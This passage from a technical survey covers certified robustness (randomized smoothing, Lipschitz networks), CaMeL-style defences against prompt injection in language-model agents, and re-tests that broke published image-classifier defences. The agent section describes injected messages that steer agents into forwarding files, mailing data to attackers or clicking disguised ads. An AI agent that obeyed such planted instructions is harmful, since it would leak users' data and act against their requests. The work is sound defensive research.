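$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

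where Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a share. A still wins as long as its expression is the larger one, which is true for every change shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so R is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. A change of length 1 moves the cloud by two standard deviations. In the worst case, that reduces A's share from 99% to 63%, so A still wins. With a change of length 1.16, the worst case is a tie.

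Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about the classifier than the two shares.

A change of length 1 can move one pixel value across the whole brightness range, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each. Spread evenly over the whole photograph, it moves each value by only two thirds of a step. The usual pixel budget allows 8 steps for every value at once, so a guarantee of radius 1 is much weaker than it may sound.

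### Choosing the noise level

Increasing σ can enlarge the certified radius, but the added noise also makes the classifier wrong more often. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate CIFAR-10 classifier for each of four noise levels. The table gives each classifier's ordinary accuracy, then its certified accuracy at four radii.

| σ | Ordinary accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
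|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

No noise level is best at every radius. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 makes it possible to certify changes of length 1.5, but it lowers ordinary accuracy by 30 points. A program could easily try several values and keep the best one for a given radius, but a person has to choose the radius.

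A badly chosen σ does less harm than a bad setting in an uncertified defence, because it leads to small certificates or none, but not to false ones.

The zeros in the table come from sampling. Nobody can calculate a neural network's vote shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and calculated a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the bound is only about 99.993%, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ, or 0.95 when σ = 0.25.

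Sampling is also slow. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, took 110 seconds. At that speed, the standard test set of 50,000 images would take 64 days, and Cohen and colleagues certified 500. Six years later, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) certified only 250, with three noise levels fixed in advance.

Getting an answer without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, though the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can look for a small change that brings the vote close to a tie, which forces the classifier to abstain even where its answer is certifiably stable.

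### Proofs about the network itself

Other methods analyse the network directly, without noise. Bound propagation starts with the range of values each pixel may take and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's output. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must be between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible final score for the predicted class is higher than the highest possible score for any other class, no allowed change can alter the answer.

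The calculated ranges are often too wide. If a and b are copies of one pixel that can have any value from 0 to 1, then a − b is always 0. Simple bound propagation treats the two as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. These errors grow from layer to layer, so the method may fail to certify a robust input.

Some verifiers always reach a definite answer, but Brau and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete for common networks, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in the 2025 edition and chose their tools' parameters before the organisers published the final tests. So people tune verifiers too, but as long as a verifier's reasoning is sound,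 poor tuning only makes it return "unknown" more often.

Another approach, which needs less computation, limits how much a network can amplify a change in its input. A network has Lipschitz constant L if a change of length d in the input never moves its list of scores by more than L × d. For Euclidean length, the certified radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by (√2 × L). If L is 1 and the two highest scores are 3 and 2, the radius is about 0.71. Computing the radius takes a single run of the network.

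In an ordinary network L is unknown, and the easy way to estimate it is to multiply the layers' constants together. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give an estimate of 1,024, which makes the radius too small to be useful. Researchers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of 1, and train them to produce large gaps between scores.

### The best certified accuracies

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents networks of this kind with up to two billion parameters. The table compares its best results with the original smoothing results at similar radii.

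| Classifier | Images | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 77% | 61% |
| Lipschitz network, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| Randomised smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Lipschitz network, 2026 | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Progress on CIFAR-10 has been substantial. One of the 2021 networks that Hu and colleagues list had a certified accuracy of 46.4% at radius 0.28. They trained their own network with extra images generated by another model, and without those images its certified accuracy was about 59%.

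On ImageNet their network still certifies fewer images at radius 1 than smoothing did in 2019, but its certificates are certain rather than 99.9% likely and take far less computation. Smoothing has also improved, mainly because researchers now put a model that removes noise in front of the classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that this model estimates the noise inaccurately. Training the classifier to be robust to those errors gave the best certified accuracies for smoothing up to then on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

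These defences are still far from perfect. Even the CIFAR-10 network with 92.7% ordinary accuracy has no certificate at radius 0.28 for about a quarter of the images it classifies correctly. A change of that size, spread evenly across an image, shifts each colour value by only about 1.3 brightness steps.

The 2026 networks also needed hand-tuning. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for two radii, and set the largest training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. They also had to choose how many of the network's features to shift between neighbouring positions in the image. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.14, certified accuracy was 53.6% with no features shifted, 73.2% with a quarter shifted and 67.4% with all of them shifted. The certificates are valid in all three versions, but with a better setting the proof covers more images.

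### Where a certificate stops

A certificate does not cover changes larger than its radius, or changes of another kind. A slight rotation barely alters what a picture shows but can change thousands of pixel values, which puts the rotated picture very far from the original in Euclidean distance.

In *Breaking certified defenses* (2020), Ghiasi and colleagues made large but hardly noticeable changes to images. Certified classifiers mislabelled the altered images and issued strong certificates for the wrong labels. The certificates were true, because small further changes would not have altered the wrong answer. The attack had moved each image beyond the radius of its original certificate. A user who sees only the altered image and a large certified radius might easily conclude that the label is trustworthy.

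Certificates can help attackers, because an attacker who knows the certified radius needn't search for smaller perturbations. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses certificates in its search. The attack found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks.

A proof can also fail to hold for the program that runs, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes a search that exploits rounding to find adversarial inputs inside the certified radii of linear classifiers and verified neural networks. Including the rounding errors in the calculated ranges fixes this. The problem is probably small for ordinary image classifiers. According to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), rounding errors in naturally trained networks with standard 32-bit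 numbers are tiny, and most certified images pass the check by a comfortable margin.

Another problem with smoothing is that about one certificate in a thousand may be false, which Hu and colleagues consider too many for security-critical uses. But if all 100,000 copies agree, reducing the permitted error rate to one in a million shortens the certified radius by only about 5%. The amount of computation needed to run so many copies seems a more serious problem.

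### Guarantees by design for language-model agents

These certificates do not carry over to prompts, which have no original version to measure a change from. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a different kind of guarantee with CaMeL, a system that protects agents (language models that can use tools such as email). CaMeL limits what can happen if malicious text fools the model.

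Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, use a similar example to explain the steps:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request but none of the messages. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the channel's messages where the privileged model cannot see them.
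3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy that allows or forbids the call.

Suppose one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the user's private files. The program has no step that forwards files, so the attack fails even if the instruction manipulates the quarantined model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that only trusted information determines which sequences of tool calls are possible. The filters in the previous section failed at recognising attacks, which CaMeL does not have to do.

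But the message might instead give a false address for Bob. The program would then follow the user's instructions but send the message to the attacker. Control-flow integrity does not prevent this, so the user depends on the policies.

The guarantee also assumes that the user's own request is trustworthy, so it does nothing against jailbreaks. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, add that CaMeL does not check the text it shows to the user. A summary could repeat a malicious instruction, and the user might follow it.

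### What the design costs

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel software, with attacks hidden in the data. Tallam and Miller put its original task success at 67%. Task success was much lower in later tests with its policies switched on. In *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL reduced attack success from 28.3% to 0.4%, but the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 87.0% to 40.4%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks.

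Both papers propose systems that compete with CaMeL, so neither team had much reason to optimise it, and *SecureClaw* used an adapted version. But Peters-Gill and colleagues, who extend CaMeL, also found a loss, even with no policies. On a benchmark of professional tasks shared among several agents, task success fell by an average of 21.6 points across five models. For the two strongest models it fell by 13.4 points, so better models may reduce the loss.

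Much of the loss comes from having to plan without seeing the data. The privileged model can't write a program that reads a tool's output unless it knows the format in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the formats to the tool descriptions. A request such as "do what this email asks" is harder to handle, because the plan depends on the untrusted text. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that defences which restrict an agent's actions can hold up even against adaptive attacks, but need a clear statement of what the user wants. People often leave the details of a request open.

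### What later work found

The guarantee for one agent does not extend to a team of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave CaMeL to three agents and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague called Julie. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent pasted the summary, unread, into its request to a third agent that sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

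Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any such team with a source of untrusted data has this weakness. Their remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents separately. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average with no defence, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and never with the remedy. But a test in which no attack succeeds doesn't guarantee security. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, and they warn that stronger attacks might still work against that model.

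Attackers can also exploit choices already in the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans need branches, such as closing a cookie notice if one appears, and an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice can trick the agent into clicking on it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) found that such attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time against this version of CaMeL, barely less than the 90.5% against an agent without CaMeL. The attacks do not violate control-flow integrity, because the plan allows every step. Zingrillo and colleagues reduced the success rate to zero by also fixing in advance which values and destinations each branch may use.

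*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies leaks in the way CaMeL tracks secret information. Suppose a program sets a public variable "rich" to true, then changes it to false if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the second step never runs, so CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as secret. A later step can send an email only if "rich" is true, which reveals that the balance is high. An injected message cannot write such a program, but a plan might happen to contain one.

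CaMeL has no proof that its information tracking is sound. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a computer-checked proof that it tracks information and enforces its policies correctly. In tests on banking tasks, it withstood all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. The proof cannot establish that the policies themselves are right.

### Who writes the policies

People have to write CaMeL's policies as Python functions for each tool. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone not allowed to read it. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies, partly because any choice of policies would have been arbitrary and affected the results. Tallam and Miller expect organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules.

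Small mistakes are enough to leave a gap. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a different defence that checked where an agent was sending things. Its hand-written list of fields to check included "recipient" and "email", but not "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", the names AgentDojo's email tool used.

Some rules also don't fit CaMeL's format, because CaMeL checks one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or passed on before the agent finishes. Their extension checks the whole plan against such rules before the plan runs, and has the privileged model repair a plan that fails. A language model can also translate rules from plain English into formal logic. This saves work, but somebody has to check the translation.

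## Re-tests of published defences for image classifiers

Most published defences have no certificate. The evidence for them is a list of failed attacks, usually chosen by the people who designed the defence. Since 2017, other researchers have attacked many of these defences again under the designers' stated threat models, and have usually found lower accuracy under attack than the designers reported.

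### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors that seven papers had proposed over the previous year. They tried each detector against an attacker who didn't know it existed, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew the method but not the trained parameters.

Six of the ten detectors were much weaker than reported even against an attacker who didn't know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the designers had. One detector, which examined the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the adversarial examples that simple attacks produced. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of those from the stronger attack and also rejected 28% of ordinary images.

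Attackers who knew the method beat all ten detectors, whether or not they also knew the parameters. Their main technique was to treat the detector's output as an extra class. A digit classifier has ten classes, so "altered" becomes the eleventh, and an ordinary attack can then push an image towards a wrong digit while keeping it out of the eleventh class. Against one detector, this worked on every image, with changes only about a tenth larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

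Another detector relied on the fact that altered MNIST digits made much more use of certain pixel patterns that hardly vary among ordinary digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border around each digit, where pixels are almost always zero because MNIST's makers centred the digits in a larger frame. Existing attacks happened to change those border pixels. Attacks that avoided the patterns went undetected, and the difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no blank border.

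Two detectors made attacks noticeably harder on MNIST. The first switched off neurons at random and checked whether the network's answer stayed the same, which raised the average change an attacker needed from 2.05 to 3.68. On CIFAR-10 it also nearly doubled the necessary change, though people often still couldn't see it. The second detector compared the network's inner values with those for ordinary images. It raised the average change to 3.81 on MNIST but made attacks no harder on CIFAR-10.

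Carlini and Wagner judged the detectors leniently. They counted a detector as broken only if it did no better than guessing even when allowed to reject up to half of all ordinary images. A real service probably could not reject even 1% of them.

### How a defence can hide its weaknesses

Gradient masking makes PGD miss adversarial examples that lie within the budget. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described three ways the design of a defence can cause this masking, and gave a remedy for each.

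Some defences contain a step with no useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Pixels at 0.43 and 0.44 both become 0.4. Since a tiny change doesn't affect the output, the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't change the pixel. But the usual budget of 8/255, or 0.031, is enough to move either pixel past 0.45, where it rounds to 0.5.

The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the image through the network to get an answer, and a backward pass, which works back from the answer to find each pixel's influence on it. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass but replaces the rounding on the backward pass with a smooth function that does nearly the same thing. The simplest such function leaves the pixel unchanged. The resulting gradient shows which way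 to change the pixel to fool the classifier, and the attacker moves it that way in small steps until it crosses 0.45. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. If the attacker also uses the substitute on the forward pass, the attack works far worse or not at all, because it targets a different model.

Other defences add randomness, for example by resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random draw may be misleading for the next. An attacker using expectation over transformation (EOT) computes the gradient for many draws and follows the average. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is 1 on average, but varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 10. A single draw has the right sign 54% of the time and the average of 100 draws has it 84% of the time, which is a large improvement over many pixels and many rounds.

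Finally, some defences run a network in a long loop to clean up the image before classifying it. Gradients computed through the loop shrink to almost nothing or grow without limit. The attacker can skip the loop with BPDA, or search only among images that the loop leaves unchanged.

Gradient masking tends to leave traces in the results. An attacker with full access can do anything that an attacker with only queries can do, so if the queries work better, the gradients are probably misleading. They are probably also misleading if a single large step works better than many small ones. Every attack should succeed when there is no limit on how much it can change the image, but *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tested classifiers for voting ballots, found that one many-step attack still left a network of a standard design with 16% accuracy.

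Gradient masking can also arise without a step like rounding. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a high degree of masking in fully differentiable networks. Designers can therefore mask gradients unintentionally and mistake the result for robustness.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues applied these techniques to all nine defences with claimed but unproven white-box robustness from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The table gives the accuracy that each defence kept. The first seven rows exclude added adversarial training.

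| Defence | What it does | Images | Accuracy after the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compress the image or rebuild it from patches of others | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing | Resizes and pads the image at random | ImageNet | 0% |
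| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects attacks from distances to neighbouring images | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards likelier ones | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on attacks against the network | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on attacks against an earlier network too | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

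The first seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of them as fully broken and the seventh, Defense-GAN, as partly broken. Defense-GAN searches for the closest image its generator can produce, and it kept some robustness only because it doesn't always find that image.

Thermometer encoding shows how even a careful test can overestimate a defence's robustness. With ten levels, it encodes a pixel value of 0.66 as 1111110000. Its designers knew that ordinary gradient attacks can't handle such inputs, so they wrote a special attack, which left the network with 50% accuracy. Another attack, BPDA, reduced this to 0%.

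The designers also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues measured 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves on its own. The network had trained against the weak special attack and so had not learned to withstand a strong one. In the original results, adversarial examples copied from another model had reduced accuracy to 67%, further than the white-box attack did, which was a sign that the white-box attack was weak.

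For random resizing, the designers considered an attack that took many more of the random patterns into account, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". EOT does this by sampling the patterns, and it reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even when an attack had to work ten times out of ten to count as successful.

### Thirteen defences with better tests

These results could have reflected how new the field was. Hardly any defence papers in 2017 included an adaptive attack, and about a third did in 2018. By 2020 nearly all of them did, so Tramèr and colleagues checked whether the newer defences were any stronger. They picked thirteen from ICLR and two other leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, keeping only one when two used the same idea, and published the results for all thirteen. In a blog post about the project, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) says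 that only three of the thirteen papers lacked a serious adaptive attack.

All thirteen re-tested defences were substantially less robust than claimed, and most were no better than an undefended model. The designers of twelve confirmed the results, and the remaining team did not reply.

No single attack would have beaten all thirteen, but none of the attacks needed a new technique. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the problem was "methodological rather than technical": the designers had the right tools and used them badly. Many had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without changing it to suit their own. The paper groups its advice under one general rule, to keep attacks as simple as possible, and six more specific ones:

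- **Attack the whole defence.** One defence compressed images before classifying them, and its designers had tested it only with attacks made for the bare classifier. An attack on both parts together had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.
- **Find the part that matters.** A "generative" classifier added up four different scores. Only one of them varied much between classes, and an attack on that score alone reduced accuracy below 5%.
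- **Choose an easier goal.** It can be simpler to imitate an ordinary image of another class than to escape from the right class. One detector was supposed to catch 71% of attacks by checking how confident the classifier was and how its answer changed under noise. Tramèr and colleagues made altered images that produced nearly the same scores as ordinary images of another class, including under noise, and it caught none.
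- **Check that the loss tracks success.** An attack can raise its loss without getting any closer to fooling the defence.
- **Try other search methods and settings.** A group of networks trained to disagree with each other had 48% accuracy in its designers' tests. Tripling PGD's step size reduced this to 26%, running 250 rounds reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack and adding a different one reduced it to 0%.
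- **Train against a strong attack.** Adding a new defence to adversarial training often made the network weaker, as with thermometer encoding.

Designers have also misread signs of gradient masking. One team reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of half the brightness range, which is enough to turn any picture plain grey. Accuracy should have been zero at that budget, so masking was present, but the team argued that the rapid fall in accuracy as the budget grew was evidence against it. A redundant pair of mathematical operations caused the masking by making the gradients numerically unstable. A corrected attack cut the defence's accuracy from 57% to under 5% at the usual budget.

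Carlini attributes these failures partly to incentives. Someone who has spent six months building a defence gains nothing by breaking it, because conferences seldom publish negative results. Each big conference was also receiving fifty to a hundred defence papers, too many for the few reviewers who knew how to check them. Tramèr and colleagues did not think software could take over this checking, and later researchers have tested that claim.

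### When the loss is wrong

Even a careful evaluation can miss the problem with losses. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the asymmetrical adversarial training defence to hold, and wrote that its designers "seemed to have done everything right".

One version has an ordinary classifier and a separate detector for each class. If the classifier labels an image "dog", the system rejects it unless the dog detector accepts it. The designers' attack first changed the classifier's label and then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. But if the classifier now labels a picture of a cat as a dog, only the dog detector matters. If the ship detector has the highest score, the attack uses its limited budget to raise that score instead. This improves the attack's loss but brings the image no closer to being accepted.

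Another version has no separate classifier and chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score. The designers' loss was again the highest score among the wrong classes. An attack could raise that score and the right class's score by the same amount, which would increase the loss without changing the answer. So even a search that found the largest possible loss might not produce a successful attack.

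Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked one wrong class at a time and kept the best of the nine attempts. Once the system assigned the image to the target class, they raised only that class's detector score. With both versions set to reject 5% of ordinary images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% in the version with a classifier and from 55% to 37% in the other. Doubling the number of rounds and adding restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point, so they thought these figures were close to the true robust accuracy.

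### The k-Winners-Take-All defence

Most of the broken defences masked gradients by accident, but Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) did so deliberately in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. They assumed that adversarial examples can't be eliminated from an accurate classifier, and tried to make them hard to find.

In an ordinary network, each layer passes on its positive values and sets the negative ones to zero. In a k-Winners-Take-All network, each layer passes on only its k largest values. If a layer has the values 5.00, 4.01, 4.00 and 1.00, and k is 2, it passes on 5.00 and 4.01. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 4.02, the layer passes on 4.02 instead of 4.01. If the next layer multiplies the second value by 2 and the third by −3, their combined contribution jumps from 8.02 to −12.06.

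A jump in one layer causes more jumps in the layers after it. Between jumps the network still has a gradient, but it is valid only in a tiny region around the current image. Xiao and colleagues proved that wider layers make these regions smaller. Training still works because it adjusts the weights using an average over many images, and a jump for one image has little effect on that average.

They also said they expected BPDA to fail because they knew of no smooth function that could approximate the whole network, and because errors would accumulate if an attacker approximated each layer separately.

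Their tests supported the defence. On CIFAR-10, with the usual limit on perturbation size, an ordinary network had 0% accuracy under attack and their network had 13.1%. Adversarial training raised these figures to 43.6% and 50.7%. They ran several gradient attacks and also tried adversarial examples made on other networks, including a separately trained copy of their own. Examples made on the copy, which they called "the strongest black-box attack", were less effective than the gradient attacks, so the usual sign of gradient masking seemed to be missing.

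Tramèr and colleagues disagreed about the copy, because two networks with the same design can be very different inside if they start training from different random values. Even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such a test can hardly refute a claim of 50% robustness. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), another outside re-test, also called the original black-box test weak. Xiao and colleagues had not tried any attack that queries the defended network itself and uses its outputs to guide the search. Their gradient attacks ran for only 20 to 40 rounds, without restarts.

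The re-test started with 400 rounds of PGD. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. Tramèr and colleagues then plotted the loss along a random direction for changes of up to 0.1%. The plot was nearly flat between sudden jumps. PGD failed because it follows the gradient, which gives the slope of one flat stretch but no information about the jumps.

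They needed the average slope of the landscape around the image instead, so in each round they estimated it from 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image. The noise in these copies was about as large as the change the attacker was allowed to make. After 100 rounds, or two million copies per image, the ordinarily trained network's accuracy was 0%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 0.16%, compared with the figure of about 50% that Xiao and colleagues had reported.

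So adding k-Winners-Take-All removed almost all the benefit of adversarial training. PGD found only weak adversarial examples during training because the network was designed to defeat PGD, and the network learned to withstand only those examples.

The case also shows how hand-tuning can go wrong. The defence has one extra setting, the share of values that each layer passes on. Xiao and colleagues tried different shares and found robustness highest at about 10%. But they measured robustness with 20 rounds of PGD, and a smaller share enlarges the jumps that hinder PGD. They were therefore choosing the share at which PGD worked worst, which may not be the one at which the network was hardest to fool.

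### Two breaks in 2024

Reviewers were still missing the same mistakes four years later. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) examined Sabre, a defence that filters noise out of an image before classifying it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, had accepted the paper on Sabre. Sabre's designers reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%.

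Their paper also reported about 93% accuracy when attacks could change each pixel by up to half the brightness range. On a set of speech recordings, it reported 83.6% accuracy without an attack and 95.7% under one. Carlini broke the defence by changing one line of its code. The designers then revised the code three times, and a similarly small change broke each revision.

| Version | Why the designers' attack had failed | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy afterwards |
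|---|---|---|---|
| Original | It used BPDA where the real gradient was available and better | Removed BPDA | 0% |
| With a rounding step | The gradient of the rounding pointed away from adversarial examples | Added BPDA | 0% |
| With a different rounding step | The gradient was zero | Skipped the rounding during the search | 0% |
| Without rounding | Following the gradient made the model more accurate | Stepped in the opposite direction | 4% |

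For the second version, Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 model himself, and the designers replied that it needed different settings. On MNIST, that version let 21% of attacks through, compared with 13% for simply rounding each pixel to black or white, a defence other researchers had published in 2017.

The designers replied that they took an adaptive attack to mean choosing the most suitable attack for each image from a fixed set. They said attacks that don't use gradients were outside their threat model, and thought accuracy could rise under attack because their defence filters noisier images more strongly. Carlini answered that anyone who can compute gradients can also ignore them. He seems right, and the designers' position greatly weakens the original claim, since a real attacker wouldn't keep to their list of attacks.

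"Ensemble everything everywhere" looked more promising. It feeds the network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the predictions of several layers, using a rule that discounts unusually high scores. Its designers, Fort and Lakshminarayanan, reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for their best version without adversarial training. They also ran an attack that started from a blank image and produced an image that looked like the target class, which researchers had previously seen in robust models.

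*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) first checks whether the original test could have detected a weakness. The researchers replaced the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and ran the original attack. The attack found one for only 60% of the images. They then built a stronger attack from known techniques and tested it on 100 CIFAR-10 images, using the version of the defence whose code the designers had published.

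| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack, a standard automatic package | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 rounds | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy that simply averages the layers' answers | 32.6% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% |
| The same, with more rounds, more random draws and another loss | 11.3% |

The attack improved most from removing the rule that combined the layers, which was masking the gradients, and from the final round of tuning. If the attack had stopped at the fifth row, the defence's measured robustness would have been more than twice its actual robustness.

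An earlier version of the re-test had a bug that let the changes grow to ten times the permitted size, because each stage of the attack measured the limit from the previous stage's output. Fort discovered the error, and the corrected attack still broke the defence. The error is a reason to check attacks as carefully as defences, and Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

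### Results from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work concerns purification, in which an image-generating model removes possible attacks before the image reaches the classifier. These defences use randomness and run in many steps, and computing the exact gradient through all the steps normally takes a lot of memory. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) presents a way to do this with a fixed amount of memory, and reports "substantial vulnerabilities" in both families of purification defence that it tested. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, other researchers had already found that tests of such defences computed wrong gradients.

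The same review describes a finding that some hyperparameter settings cause gradient masking in TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, and make it look more robust than it is. Anyone who picks hyperparameters by their score against a standard attack may therefore choose these settings, as happened with k-Winners-Take-All.

Masking can also target attackers who only send queries. A defence called AAA alters the scores a model returns to mislead attackers who follow them. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) found that an attacker can follow the scores until progress stops, go against them for a while, and keep alternating. This reduced the accuracy of one version of AAA from 61.7% to 41.5%. The paper proposes a competing defence, which created an incentive to look for weaknesses in AAA, but the attack is simple enough for others to check.

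*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression, one of the input transformations that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018, on AI agents reading web pages that contained altered images. Accuracy fell from 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the compression to 8.3% when the attacker took it into account. Adding random noise did little better, with accuracy falling from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop is much larger than the margin of error.

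Attackers have also begun to target variants of adversarial training. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) presents an attack designed for classifiers with extra "dummy" classes meant to absorb altered images.

### Selection and survival

A successful attack on a defence is strong evidence because anyone can check whether the altered image is within the perturbation budget and whether the model gets it wrong. The attack refutes the claimed accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the idea behind the defence is useless. Tramèr and colleagues broke ME-Net, which deletes pixels at random and fills them in again, but the classifier inside it still got about 10% of attacked images right without that step. That is unusual for a network with no adversarial training, and suggests that training on damaged images helps a little.

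The number of breaks is weaker evidence about defences in general. The 2018 study covered every eligible defence at one conference, so nobody could have picked the weak ones. The 2020 study used hand-picked cases, so its thirteen breaks out of thirteen don't show that every defence fails. Outsiders may also be more likely to examine a defence like Sabre because its results look implausible. Conferences may add to this selection bias. Carlini complained in 2020 that reviewers rejected modest defences with narrow threat models and accepted papers with spectacular claims, which were more likely to be wrong.

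Carlini was an author of all five main re-tests from 2017 to 2024, so they are not fully independent of one another. This matters more for the defences that survived than for the breaks, which the designers could check for themselves. Survival only means that a few skilled people failed to find a better attack in the time they had. Most of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study had already survived an adaptive attack by their own designers.

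Adversarial training has withstood re-testing longest. Mądry and colleagues reported that their network classified 46% of images correctly under white-box attack, and Athalye and colleagues measured 47% in 2018, so the network misclassified more than half of the attacked images even within its own threat model. The only other defence that held up in those re-tests, cascade adversarial training, also trains on attacks. It kept 15% accuracy at half the usual perturbation budget, about what its designers had claimed. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that every kind of defence without a proof, except adversarial training, had ended up broken. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, lowers ordinary accuracy and doesn't protect against kinds of change not seen in training.

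## Re-tests of published defences for language models

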